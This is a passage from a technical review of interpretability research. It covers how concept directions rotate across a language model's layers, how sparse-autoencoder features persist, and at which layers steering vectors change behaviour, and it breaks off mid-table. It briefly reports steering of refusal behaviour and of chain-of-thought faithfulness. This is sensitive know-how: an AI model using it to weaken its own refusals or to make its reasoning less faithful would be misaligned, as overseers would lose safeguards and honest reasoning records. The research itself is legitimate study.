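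Kocielnik and colleagues' study of risk-taking supports the general picture with a different set of directions. They modelled the absolute cosine between the directions from each pair of methods, within each layer, using the kinds of source the two methods came from, the relative depth and the model. The kinds of source accounted for 60% of the variation, adding depth explained another 4.5%, and adding the model 0.6%. Directions that changed a model's reported appetite for risk were almost perpendicular to directions that changed its actual choices, at every depth the researchers steered. But directions from similar methods moved closer together between about a quarter and half of the depth, then stayed about that close, so the stable arrangement seems to form by the middle of the network.

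When comparing two concepts, it is better to take the cosine within each layer, where both directions have turned together, and then average over layers. Kocielnik and colleagues report that averaging each direction over the layers first changes the result by a factor of about eight. They attribute this to rotation, but rotation alone would not cause the change. If two concepts' directions have a cosine of 0.6 at every layer, and each is perpendicular to both concepts' directions at all other layers, their averages also have a cosine of 0.6. The use of absolute values may be the larger cause, since cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 average to 0.1 if their signs are dropped and to 0 if they are kept.

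A shared rotation also means that vectors from different layers can have a low cosine similarity and still do the same thing. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built vectors that make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a hint planted in the question. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector from one dataset came from an early layer and did not align with the vectors from two other datasets, yet steering with it still worked across datasets. Rotation between the layers is one possible reason for the mismatch.

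### Zones in which a concept forms

Gangloff's drift is an average over all layers. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) looks for stretches of layers in which a direction changes and then settles. Henry gives each layer a separation score, which is the distance between the mean activations with and without the concept, divided by the spread within the two groups. The score often has several peaks when plotted against depth. A Concept Allocation Zone runs from the valley before one peak to the valley after it. Henry sets no minimum score for a zone, so a concept's zones together cover the whole network.

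Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how far directions turn inside these zones. The study used 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 17 concepts such as sentiment, formality and deception, with about 250 pairs of passages per concept. Henry withdrew several of the original claims in the second version (August 2026), which is the source of all figures below.

Across the 493 combinations of model and concept, the absolute cosine between the directions at the first and last layer of a zone averaged 0.285. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations. Model averages ranged from 0.10 for GPT-2 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-3B, with no clear trend by size. For comparison, Henry split the passages in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. Henry calls this value the noise floor,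 although it is the practical ceiling for a cosine between layers.

Henry's average cosine of 0.285 depends on where the zones begin and end. Wider zones have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), as expected if directions drift steadily. The 29 models have 27.5 layers on average, and a concept has 2.21 zones, so a typical zone spans about 12 layers. At Gangloff's cosine of 0.89 per layer, 11 steps would give a cosine of 0.28, almost exactly Henry's average. The match is partly coincidence, because Henry's directions turned faster. Their reported average rotation of 0.295 per layer corresponds to a cosine of about 0.70, and 11 independent steps of that size would give only 0.02. Either successive turns partly cancel, or narrow zones with few steps raise the average.

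Early layers also lower the average. The zones cover the whole network, so every concept has exactly one zone that starts at the first layer. In 113 combinations this is the only zone, so the cosine is between the directions at the network's first and last layers. Henry averages the zones within each combination before averaging the combinations, so zones that start at the first layer get 55% of the total weight, although they make up only 45% of all 1,091 zones.

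Even if all the first-layer zones had a cosine of 0, the remaining zones would have to average only 0.64 to produce 0.285 overall. A cosine of 0.64 is an angle of 50°, so directions that begin later in the network still turn a good deal. Henry's alternative average, which gives each zone equal weight, is higher, at 0.342, and allows a rough estimate. If the first-layer zones had one typical cosine and all other zones another, the two averages would put these at 0.03 and 0.60. This probably exaggerates the difference, because equal weighting also favours concepts with many narrow zones, which have higher cosines anyway. Early layers may well account for much of the low overall average.

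### Does it help to wait until the turning stops?

Henry originally proposed taking the direction from the end of a zone, where it should have settled. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* described a detector that found the layer where rotation fell below a threshold. According to the second version, no such detector existed. The "handoff layer" is the first layer after the zone, or the last layer of the network if the zone ends there.

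Whether a direction has settled by the end of a zone has to be measured. The cosine across the single step out of a zone averaged 0.906, but in 493 of the 1,091 zones this step compares the final layer with itself, so the cosine is 1 by construction. In the other 598 zones the average was 0.828, which is steadier than the average of about 0.70 inside the zones but still more turning than Gangloff found between ordinary adjacent layers. The average rose with depth, from 0.814 at the end of a concept's shallowest zone to 0.844, 0.863 and 0.905 at the ends of the next three. Directions seem to turn more slowly in later layers, but Henry found no point at which they stop and did not measure whether they persist to the output.

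To compare layers, Henry removed the concept direction from the model's activations and measured how much of the separation was left at the final layer. Removing a unit vector u means replacing each activation h by

h − (h·u)u

One intervention used the directions at the handoff layers of all the concept's zones, and the other used the directions at the separation peaks. The intervention at the handoff layers removed more of the separation in 341 of 493 combinations (69%).

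Handoff layers usually come later than the peaks, however, and this alone gives them an advantage because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept after it is removed. To control for this, Henry replaced each handoff layer with another layer at about the same depth, chosen without regard to settling. The handoff layers won 53% of comparisons against these replacements, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.46).

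The first version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion from a similar control, which removed the direction at only one layer, while the handoff condition removed it at 2.57 layers on average and reached much deeper into the network. The handoff condition's large advantage disappeared when the control used the same number of layers at matching depths. The corrected control is still imperfect, because the deepest zone always ends at the final layer, leaving no later layer to compare, and in 453 of the 493 combinations at least one control layer had to come from inside a zone. If settling mattered much, though, using control layers from inside zones should have favoured the handoff layers.

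The choice between the handoff layer and the peak layer also made no detectable difference to how well a concept could be read. In six of the models, Henry fitted directions at both layers and tested them on held-out passages. The average AUC differed by less than 0.006, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The evidence supports measuring how a direction turns, but it gives no reason to prefer the layer where a zone ends over another layer at similar depth.

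### Turning or noise?

A low cosine between two layers can come from a real turn or from poor estimates. Think of each estimate as the true direction plus random error, and let r be the cosine that two estimates from independent samples would have at the same layer. If the errors at two layers are unrelated, then

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Henry's reference value of 0.970 comes from the layer where separation peaks and estimates are most precise. Zones begin and end in the valleys of the separation curve or at the ends of the network, where estimates are noisier. If the direction were constant and noise alone produced the measured cosine of 0.285, r at the first layer of the zone would have to be about 0.08, which means the estimates there would be almost entirely noise.

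This is unlikely for most zones, as Henry also argues, but more plausible for zones that start at the first layer. Henry reads the last token of each passage, and after one layer that token carries little information from the rest of the passage; Gangloff's AUC there was only about 0.66. Henry had the stored data to measure r at the first layers of zones but did not do so.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some evidence on how the precision of probe directions changes with depth. Reblitz-Richardson fitted probes for six moral themes, such as care and loyalty, in two 16-layer models. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples, from 32 pairs of sentences. To test the directions, Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed, refitted the probe, and took the cosine between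 the new direction and the original. Over 200 repetitions, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in later layers. Reblitz-Richardson uses 0.8 as the threshold for a stable direction.

That threshold is lenient because each resample reuses the original sentences and so includes their noise. For a difference in means, resampling adds a second error about as large as the first and perpendicular to it, so even a direction that is pure noise has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with its resampled version. Likewise, a cosine of 0.74 to 0.80 with the resampled version corresponds to only 0.17 to 0.44 between estimates from two independent samples of 32 pairs. Trained probes may not follow this formula exactly, but the early values are close to what noise would give, and some of the rotation that researchers measure there is probably not real.

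If the error falls with sample size in the usual way, 250 pairs would raise those cosines between independent estimates from between 0.17 and 0.44 to between about 0.62 and 0.86. Even at 0.62, with Henry's 0.970 at the other end of a zone, noise would lower the measured cosine of a constant direction only to 0.78. This suggests that noise in the early layers explains only part of the gap between 0.285 and 0.970. The estimate extrapolates from moral themes in small models, though, and Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all tokens, which makes early layers easier to read.

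The shape of the activations also changes with depth, which could affect how precisely a concept's direction can be estimated. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, estimated the number of independent directions in which activations vary around a given text. In Pythia, Qwen and Apertus models, this number rose from the early to the middle layers and then fell or levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson found the least stable concept vectors in early layers, even though activations there vary in fewer directions than in the middle layers, so the strength of the concept's signal probably matters more than the number of directions. Domenichelli and colleagues also found that surface properties, such as the number and length of words, contributed more to predicting the geometry in early layers. An early direction may therefore pick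 up accidental differences in length or wording between the two sets of texts used to compute it. However, their study does not measure concept directions, so its bearing on rotation is indirect. Their estimates were also unstable for small neighbourhoods, and they settled on the 1,000 nearest texts.

Noise can also dominate a direction that looks perfectly usable by other measures. In Gemma-2-2b, two halves of Henry's passages gave directions with a cosine of only 0.760 at the separation peak, against 0.966 to 0.975 in the seven other models. Yet trained probes could classify held-out passages in this model with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.999. The concepts were readable, but differences between individual pairs of passages were spread over many more dimensions than in other models, and 250 pairs were too few to average them out. Henry describes the agreement between two estimates from n pairs each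 by

cosine = 1/(1 + c/n)

with a median c of about 49 for Gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2. To reach a cosine of 0.95, GPT-2 needs about 63 pairs in each estimate and Gemma-2-2b about 930.

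## Which sparse-autoencoder features persist across layers

A concept direction found from labelled examples depends on which examples the researcher collects, and it may combine several things those examples share. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split a layer's activations into thousands of narrower directions without using labels. Researchers interpret these directions afterwards and can then compare them across layers.

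### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

An SAE rewrites an activation h as a long list of feature strengths z, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, called its decoder vector, so ĥ is a weighted sum of decoder vectors plus a constant. Training reduces the difference between ĥ and h while keeping most entries of z at zero, which favours directions that explain a lot about a few activations. For Gemma-2-2b, a public set of SAEs turns the 2,304 numbers of an activation into 16,384 features, of which about 60 to 140 are active for a typical token. A language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most.

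Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Each SAE orders its features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at layer 10 doesn't correspond to feature 500 at layer 11. A concept that persists in the residual stream takes up a separate entry in each layer's SAE. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which three persistent features take up 13 entries across layers.

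Lindsey and colleagues distinguish two ways to match features across layers. Two features can count as the same if they point in the same direction, or if they are active on the same inputs. The two criteria give different results whenever a concept stays active from one layer to the next but its direction changes.

### Pairing features one to one

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treated the dictionaries at two layers as the same list in a different order. They looked for the permutation P that minimises

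Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_P(i)‖²

where aᵢ is a feature's vector at one layer and b_P(i) is the vector of its partner at the other. Activations grow longer with depth, and so do the thresholds above which these SAEs count a feature as active. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiplied each decoder vector by its feature's threshold before matching, which improved the pairs.

A language model then compared the descriptions of paired features in Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers. Almost no pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, and the share that did began to rise only after layer 10. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity in meaning declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

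The poor matches in early layers may be partly due to differences between the SAEs. The average number of active features per token fell from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rose to 125 at layer 4. Matches between SAEs with more similar averages predicted the next layer's activations better.

One-to-one pairing causes its own errors. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.94 and 0.71 with features C and D at the next layer, and feature B has cosines of 0.87 and −0.09 with them. For vectors of length 1, the method maximises the sum of the cosines. Pairing A with C and B with D gives 0.85, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.58. The method therefore pairs A with D, although C is much closer to A. It also gives every feature a partner, even if the feature's concept is absent from the other layer.

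### Tracing where features come from

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features by their activations rather than their directions, and did not require every feature to have a match in the next layer. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and counted a feature as passed on if its activation had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of any feature in the next layer. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in later layers up to 80% did.

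A feature that seems to vanish might still be in the residual stream but missing from the next SAE's dictionary. Balcells and colleagues looked for vanished features in the part of the activation that the next SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. Some features probably split or merge. For example, a feature for the word "evidence" at layer 2 was linked to one for evidence in court at layer 4.

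*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) again matches features by direction but drops the one-to-one rule. Its method pairs each feature with the decoder vector that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so several features can share a match. In a test between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma-2-2b, this simpler rule predicted the next layer's activations better than the one-to-one permutation did.

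The rule works in both directions. Forward matching shows where a feature goes, and backward matching shows where it came from. Laptev and colleagues mostly match backward, comparing a feature with the previous layer's output and with what the current layer's attention and feed-forward parts write:

| Best cosine with the previous layer's output | Best cosine with what this layer writes | Likely origin |
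|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Carried over and modified |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

To check these origins, they recorded which matched features were active together on four kinds of text. There was no clear pattern up to layer 5. Layers 6 to 15 were fairly steady, and from layer 16 on, more and more features came only from the previous layer's output. New features from the feed-forward parts peaked for the last time around layer 18 and then became rarer. These boundaries are near 25% and 70% of the network's depth, where Gangloff found breaks in the directions of mathematical concepts.

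Many features remain unexplained. The largest group in Gemma-2-2b had no active match, which may be due to matching errors or sporadic activity. The same feature could also fall into different groups in different contexts.

A chain of matched features can change in meaning across layers. One chain that ends in a feature for particle physics spans the whole network, although no single direction persists throughout. It begins with features about experiments and abstract physics. At layer 7, its feature has a cosine of only 0.3 with its match in the previous layer's output, but 0.82 with a feed-forward feature about datasets and measurement. At layer 17, another feed-forward feature shifts the chain's meaning towards the theory of forces between particles.

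### One dictionary for all layers

Training a single SAE on the activations of every layer removes the need for matching features across layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this mainly for Pythia models in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in all later layers.

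Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at many layers, but for any one token a feature was usually active at a single layer. Lawson and colleagues measured this spread by the variance of the layer numbers at which a feature is active. A feature's variance over all tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together, while its variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. If the activity of all features together were spread evenly over 24 layers, a feature with 70% of that variance would have a standard deviation of about six layers. If its variance for a single token were 5% of its variance over all tokens, the standard deviation for that token would be little more than one layer.

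Rotation is one likely cause. Each feature in this dictionary has the same direction at every layer, so the SAE needs several features to represent a concept whose direction changes across layers. The training method may also contribute, because it keeps only the 32 strongest features for each activation, and a feature whose strength stays constant can drop out when others grow stronger. Lawson and colleagues tried to undo the rotation with the tuned lens, but the results remained similar.

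Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder reads all layers at once and lets a feature's direction change between them. It gives each feature one strength per token but a separate decoder vector for each layer. In an 18-layer model, most features peaked at one layer, but many had long decoder vectors at most or all layers. The directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even at layers where the feature remained strong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a feature may grow gradually across layers because several layers build it together, or because one layer forms it and later layers amplify it.

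Later work showed that long decoder vectors at many layers are weak evidence of a multi-layer feature. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. They set each layer's input to zero in turn, measured how much each feature's strength changed, and divided the sum of the changes by the largest one. The result is 8 if a feature depends equally on all eight layers and 1 if it depends on only one. In a standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, the ratio averaged about 2, although the same ratio computed from the lengths of the decoder vectors was above 7. The concepts may still have been present in the other layers, because a crosscoder that can detect a concept from one layer gains little from using seven more.

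### The steadiest features are often single words

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used separate SAEs to study which kinds of feature keep their direction across layers. They counted a feature as lost if no feature at the next layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with it.

| Step between layers | Features lost in GPT-2 small | Features lost in Gemma-2-2b |
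|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 87% | 83% |
| 1 to 2 | 16% | 52% |
| Later steps | 30 to 40% | Under 5% |

The largest break in both models comes at the start, where attention begins to mix information between tokens. Balcells and colleagues used the same GPT-2 dictionaries and found that up to 80% of features appeared or disappeared at later layers, so the share of features that persist depends heavily on the criterion. A cosine of 0.3 allows two directions to differ by 73°, but is still well above the roughly 0.15 expected for the best match among 24,576 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

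Features can persist less than this even when layers share a residual stream. In a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found a match at the adjacent layer for only 2 to 3% of features.

Cho and colleagues then compared the written descriptions of matched features in GPT-2. The average similarity was 0.682 for the most persistent pairs and 0.157 for the least persistent. In Gemma-2-2b the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. Nearly all the persistent GPT-2 pairs they inspected were single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, in this case names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott".

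Comparing descriptions probably favours names, because two descriptions of a feature for "Cruz" will both contain the word. Balcells and colleagues traced a feature for panic through six layers with correlations of at least 0.96, yet its descriptions ranged from "instances of the word 'panic'" to a sense of urgency or crisis. The claim that most of the persistent pairs are single-token features is also based on inspection. Cho and colleagues found the three names at layers 5 and 6, but by their strict definition they count only two single-token features at each of those layers.

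Comparing directions directly gives better support. Between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2, the similarity of single-token features to their matches was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other features. This is probably because the embedding puts a token's identity into the residual stream, so no later layer has to compute it. The decoder vectors of single-token features had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with their token's embedding, compared with 0.39 for other features.

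A constant direction across layers therefore does not indicate that a feature represents an abstract concept. But the evidence does not show that abstract features change direction fastest, because the comparison group contains all other features, including other abstract ones.

Demou and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They changed the crosscoder's training to favour features that it can read from several layers. The features that depended on the most layers responded to meanings, such as US states or words for negative feelings, while those that depended on one layer responded to digits or punctuation. But a crosscoder's features can change direction between layers. The concept of a US state may be available throughout the middle layers even if its direction changes, while a name keeps a nearly fixed direction.

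### Why features can stay put while concepts turn

Laptev and colleagues write that most features in the residual stream remain relatively unchanged across layers, and attribute this to Balagansky and colleagues. But Balagansky and colleagues reported weaker results, in which similar meanings were rare before layer 10 and faded over about five layers. Still, the claim seems hard to reconcile with the low cosine similarities that Henry and Kocielnik and colleagues found for labelled concepts.

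Part of the difference comes from how far apart the compared layers are. Small rotations add up, so a direction can easily pass a threshold of 0.3 between every pair of adjacent layers and still end up far from where it started. It would count as persistent in studies that match adjacent layers, but a comparison across Henry's zones, which typically span about 12 layers, would show a large rotation.

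Matching also selects for similarity, because it picks the closest of thousands of decoder vectors and excludes features without a good match from the persistent group. By contrast, a researcher who estimates the direction for deception at two layers has only one candidate at each, so the cosine between them is not selected to be high.

Finally, a labelled direction is a sum of many features, so it can rotate even if none of those features do. Suppose the difference in means for a concept consists of ten perpendicular features of equal weight, and each layer replaces two of them with new ones. A matching study would report that 80% of the features are unchanged from one layer to the next, and the cosine between the old and new differences in means would be 0.8, because they share eight of ten equal parts. If each layer replaces features at random, the expected cosine after five layers is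 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Changes in the features' relative weights would also rotate the sum.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Lindsey and colleagues saw individual crosscoder features drift too. Some of that drift may again come from averaging, since a feature's decoder vector at each layer probably includes whatever that layer tends to add on the same inputs. But Lindsey and colleagues also compared features' directions just before a feed-forward part with the same features' directions in its output. The two were only weakly related, which suggests that feed-forward parts pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction.

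## Where adding a direction changes behaviour

A concept's direction changes from layer to layer, so a steering vector has to suit the layer where researchers add it. They usually find a good layer with a sweep, in which they estimate the direction at every layer, add each estimate at its own layer while the model writes, and compare how much the output changes. Researchers commonly expect the best layer to be near the middle. Braun, for example, steers Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 of 32 and cites earlier work that found steering worked best around the middle layers.

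### Pushing equally hard at every layer

A sweep that uses the same steering strength at every layer can mislead, because activations usually get longer with depth and a vector of fixed length becomes smaller relative to them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The first two lengths below follow from the steering strengths reported in the paper, and the other two are the paper's own measurements.

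| Layer | Average length of an activation | Relative size of a vector of length 100 | Turn it causes if perpendicular | Length needed for a relative size of 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 213 | 47% | 25° | 198 |
| 26 | 323 | 31% | 17° | 300 |
| 27 | 411 | 24% | 14° | 382 |
| 28 | 285 | 35% | 19° | 265 |

Relative size matters because each layer's attention and feed-forward parts rescale the activation to a standard length before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction. Adding a perpendicular vector r times as long as the activation turns the activation by arctan r. A vector of length 100 therefore turns it nearly twice as far at layer 24 as at layer 27, and a sweep with this vector would favour layer 24 even if both layers were equally suitable.

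Gangloff's correction sets the strength to the same fraction of the typical activation length at every layer. The last column of the table uses 93%. Braun adds the difference in means at its full length, which is a rough correction of the same kind because the difference tends to grow with the activations.

### Sweeps peak at different depths

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tested four behaviours in three chat models, comparing three layers in each case. They estimated how strongly the output responds to small changes of the steering vector in different directions, then used as their vector only the part of the difference in means that lies along the least sensitive directions. The best layer was the one where this vector least often favoured an unwanted first token over a wanted one.

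| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (from 7, 14, 21) | 16 (from 8, 16, 24) | 15 (from 8, 15, 21) |
| Correcting misconceptions | 14 (from 10, 14, 16) | 14 (from 10, 14, 16) | 19 (from 19, 20, 21) |
| Respectful replies to provocation | 10 (from 10, 16, 22) | 20 (from 10, 12, 20) | 21 (from 8, 15, 21) |
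| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (from 10, 16, 20) | 10 (from 10, 16, 20) | 8 (from 8, 10, 12) |

The best layers lie anywhere from 25 to 75% of the depth, and no behaviour has its best layer at the same relative depth in all three models. But three candidate layers per case are too few to locate a peak. In eight of the twelve cases the best layer was the earliest or latest candidate, so a better one may lie outside the range tested. Picking one of the three candidates at random would also give eight such cases on average. Every candidate lay between 25 and 79% of the depth, so the comparison could not have found a peak in the last few layers.

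It is also unclear how much better the best layers performed than the others. Azizi and colleagues list how often steering at each of the best layers pushed behaviour the wrong way, but in ten of the twelve cases the rate equals the layer's relative depth, such as 71% for layer 20 of 28. They probably mixed up the two figures.

Vo and colleagues swept all 28 layers of their model. They fine-tuned three copies of it to prefer owls and took the average difference between the copies' activations and the original model's on the same prompts, at the last token. They then added this direction to the original model at every token it generated, with a relative size of 93%, and asked it to choose an animal. At layers 1 to 20, at most 2% of the answers mentioned an owl. The later layers gave these results:

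| Layer | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention an owl | 12% | 20% | 30% | 72% | 80% | 98% | 51% | 8% |

The peak is at 93% of the depth, far from the middle. A weak push does not explain why steering failed at the earlier layers. Steering at layer 16 shortened the answers by 14%, compared with 19% at layer 26, so it did disturb the model. The push was also large compared with the shift that training produced. Along this direction, the models with the owl preference differed from the original by 19% of the activation's length at layer 8 and by 42% at layer 24. A push of 93% of the activation's length is about five times the shift at layer 8 but only about twice the shift at layer 24.

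The late peak may depend more on the behaviour and the vector than on the model. The test counts a single word, and the direction comes from the token just before the model names an animal. In late layers, part of that direction probably makes the word "owl" itself more likely. A second direction, which contrasts the original model's activations on prompts about owls and about dolphins, already produced owls in almost every answer at layer 23. At half the strength, it produced owls in 10 to 21% of answers at layers 17 to 20. Vo and colleagues note that other researchers steered the same model at layers 16 and 20.

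Strength can also change which layer looks best. A third direction, which contrasts owl prompts with neutral ones, produced owls in 94% of the answers when added at layer 25 with a relative size of 70%. At a relative size of 93%, owls appeared in 14% of the answers at layer 26 and 1% at layer 27, because the text broke down and no longer contained the word. A careful sweep must therefore test several strengths at each layer, which is slow, and some methods are meant to predict the best layer instead.

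The middle of the network is a reasonable first guess for where to add a direction, since most of these peaks lie between a quarter and three quarters of the depth. But that range covers half the network, and anyone who tried only the middle would have thought the owl direction was useless.

### Reading a concept and writing it

The models with the owl preference differed from the original model in the expected direction on every prompt and at all 28 layers, but adding the direction had a clear effect only in the last eight layers.

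The layers before a given point in the network determine how the activations there differ between texts, and so which direction can be used to read a concept. The layers after that point determine which changes to the activations affect the output, so a direction that works for reading a concept may not work for steering.

Gangloff measured how far they agree by comparing each concept vector, which reads the concept, with a writing vector, the direction that most increases the logit of the concept's name. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector εu at layer l, where u has length 1. The activation at the last layer then changes by about εJu. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the last activation responds to small changes at layer l, averaged over ordinary texts. The change in the name's logit is

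ε (g ⊙ U_name) · Ju = ε [Jᵀ(g ⊙ U_name)] · u

where U_name is the name's row in the unembedding matrix, g holds the weights of the model's final rescaling, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The dot product is largest when u points along the vector in square brackets, so that is the writing vector. Any other direction has a smaller effect, in proportion to its cosine with the writing vector. With a cosine of 0.02, it takes 50 times the strength to raise the logit equally.

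Gangloff compared 48 emotions with mathematical concepts in a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. These are the cosines for names that consist of a single token:

| | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions (average) | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mathematical concepts (median) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Typical size for unrelated directions | 0.017 | 0.014 |

The emotion vectors are far from parallel to their writing vectors, but they need only 11 to 18 times the writing vector's strength. Mathematical concept vectors need 50 to 100 times, which is too strong to use because the text became incoherent above a relative size of about 0.55. For example, if the writing vector needed a relative size of 0.02, a concept vector with a cosine of 0.02 with the writing vector would need a relative size of 1.

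The cosine also predicted which mathematical concepts could be steered. Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much a concept vector raised their probability. For emotions, the median rank of the concept's own name was between 20 and 60. For mathematical concepts with technical names, it was between 1,500 and 29,000. But the ten mathematical concepts with the highest cosines had a median rank of 13 in the smaller model and 131 in the larger one, so alignment with the writing vector seems to matter more than whether the concept is mathematical.

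Gangloff suggests that the difference comes from the words that can follow a text. The next word in a sad or cheerful text often reflects its tone. In a mathematical text, the next word is often a connecting word that would be the same for any concept.

Alignment also changes with depth. In the larger, 64-layer model, Gangloff tested how often a concept vector was closer to the writing vector for its own name than to those for 11 similar concepts. This would happen 8% of the time by chance.

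| | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 56% | 76% | 87% |
| Mathematical concepts named by a common word, such as "ring" | 14% | 32% | 83% |
| Other mathematical concepts | 6% | 19% | 64% |

Concept vectors match the words for their concepts best near the output, where activations increasingly represent the next token rather than the input. This fits the late peak for owls, since that experiment also counted how often a word appeared. The pattern may not hold for behaviours such as honesty, which no single word expresses. The writing vector is limited in the same way because it promotes a name, and a text can be about groups without containing the word "group". If a name has several tokens, the vector promotes only the first.

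### Training a vector for each layer

If directions used to read information from activations are poor at changing the output, training a vector specifically to do so should make more layers usable. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, did this for mathematical reasoning. They added one vector, initially zero, at one layer and trained it with reinforcement learning to make the model solve more problems, keeping all other weights fixed. They repeated this for every layer. Because training sets the vector's length as well as its direction, differences in activation length matter much less.

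Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, has 28 layers, which they number from 0 to 27.

| Where they trained the vector | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | 14% |
| One of layers 0 to 22 | 35 to 40% |
| Layer 23 or 24 | 21% |
| Layer 25 or 26 | 37 to 38% |
| Layer 27 (the last) | 29% |
| All layers together | 43% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of a vector | 44% |

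Adding a vector at any one of the first 23 layers achieved 71 to 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Layers 14 to 16, in the middle, scored best, but only by a small margin. Sinii and colleagues traced a dip at layers 23 and 24 to the rescaling at the input to layer 25.

The curve was also fairly flat in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but this is weaker evidence. Vectors at layers 0 to 21 raised the score from 12% to between 21 and 25%. Without a vector, the model scored 21.5% when it always chose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the model less random, which vectors at many layers could do equally well. In the Qwen model, always choosing the most probable token gave only 25%, so the vectors there did considerably more.

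Vectors with similar scores might all do the same thing, if an early vector turned into the later layer's vector on its way through the network. To test this, Sinii and colleagues computed the shift that a vector sᵢ at layer i causes at a later layer l,

Δₗ(x) = hₗ(x; sᵢ) − hₗ(x)

where hₗ(x; sᵢ) is the activation for input x with the vector added and hₗ(x) is the activation without it. One layer later, the shifts for different inputs still pointed largely the same way, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to their average. The cosine fell further on but stayed above 0.3. Yet the shifts were nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at the later layer.

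Sinii and colleagues conclude from this that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. Because perpendicular vectors can sometimes have the same effect, the researchers also trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones. These performed worse, which shows that the direction at a given layer is not arbitrary.

The layers' vectors acted through different mechanisms in the middle of the network, but their effects became similar again at the output. For any two of layers 0 to 26, the average shifts that their vectors caused in the final activation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

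The last layer's vector was the exception, with a cosine of only about 0.21 to the others. No later layer can process it, so it adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of context. Its main effect was to make answers begin with "To". When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to the prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

The flat curve suggests that much of the layer dependence in ordinary sweeps comes from how researchers obtain the vector. Adding a vector at most layers of the Qwen model could improve its mathematics once the vector had been trained to work with the layers that follow. But mathematical accuracy is a different target from naming an owl, so a better test would compare trained vectors with differences in means across layers for the same behaviour.

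### How much could another layer fix?

Steering often fails on some models, behaviours or inputs. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried every layer, which largely ruled out a poor choice of layer as the explanation. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families on 11 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or translating it. The steering methods compress examples of a task into one vector, which should make the model perform the task without examples in its prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the activation. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at the same layer.

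The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the best layer reached a given fraction of the accuracy the model has with five examples in its prompt.

| | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
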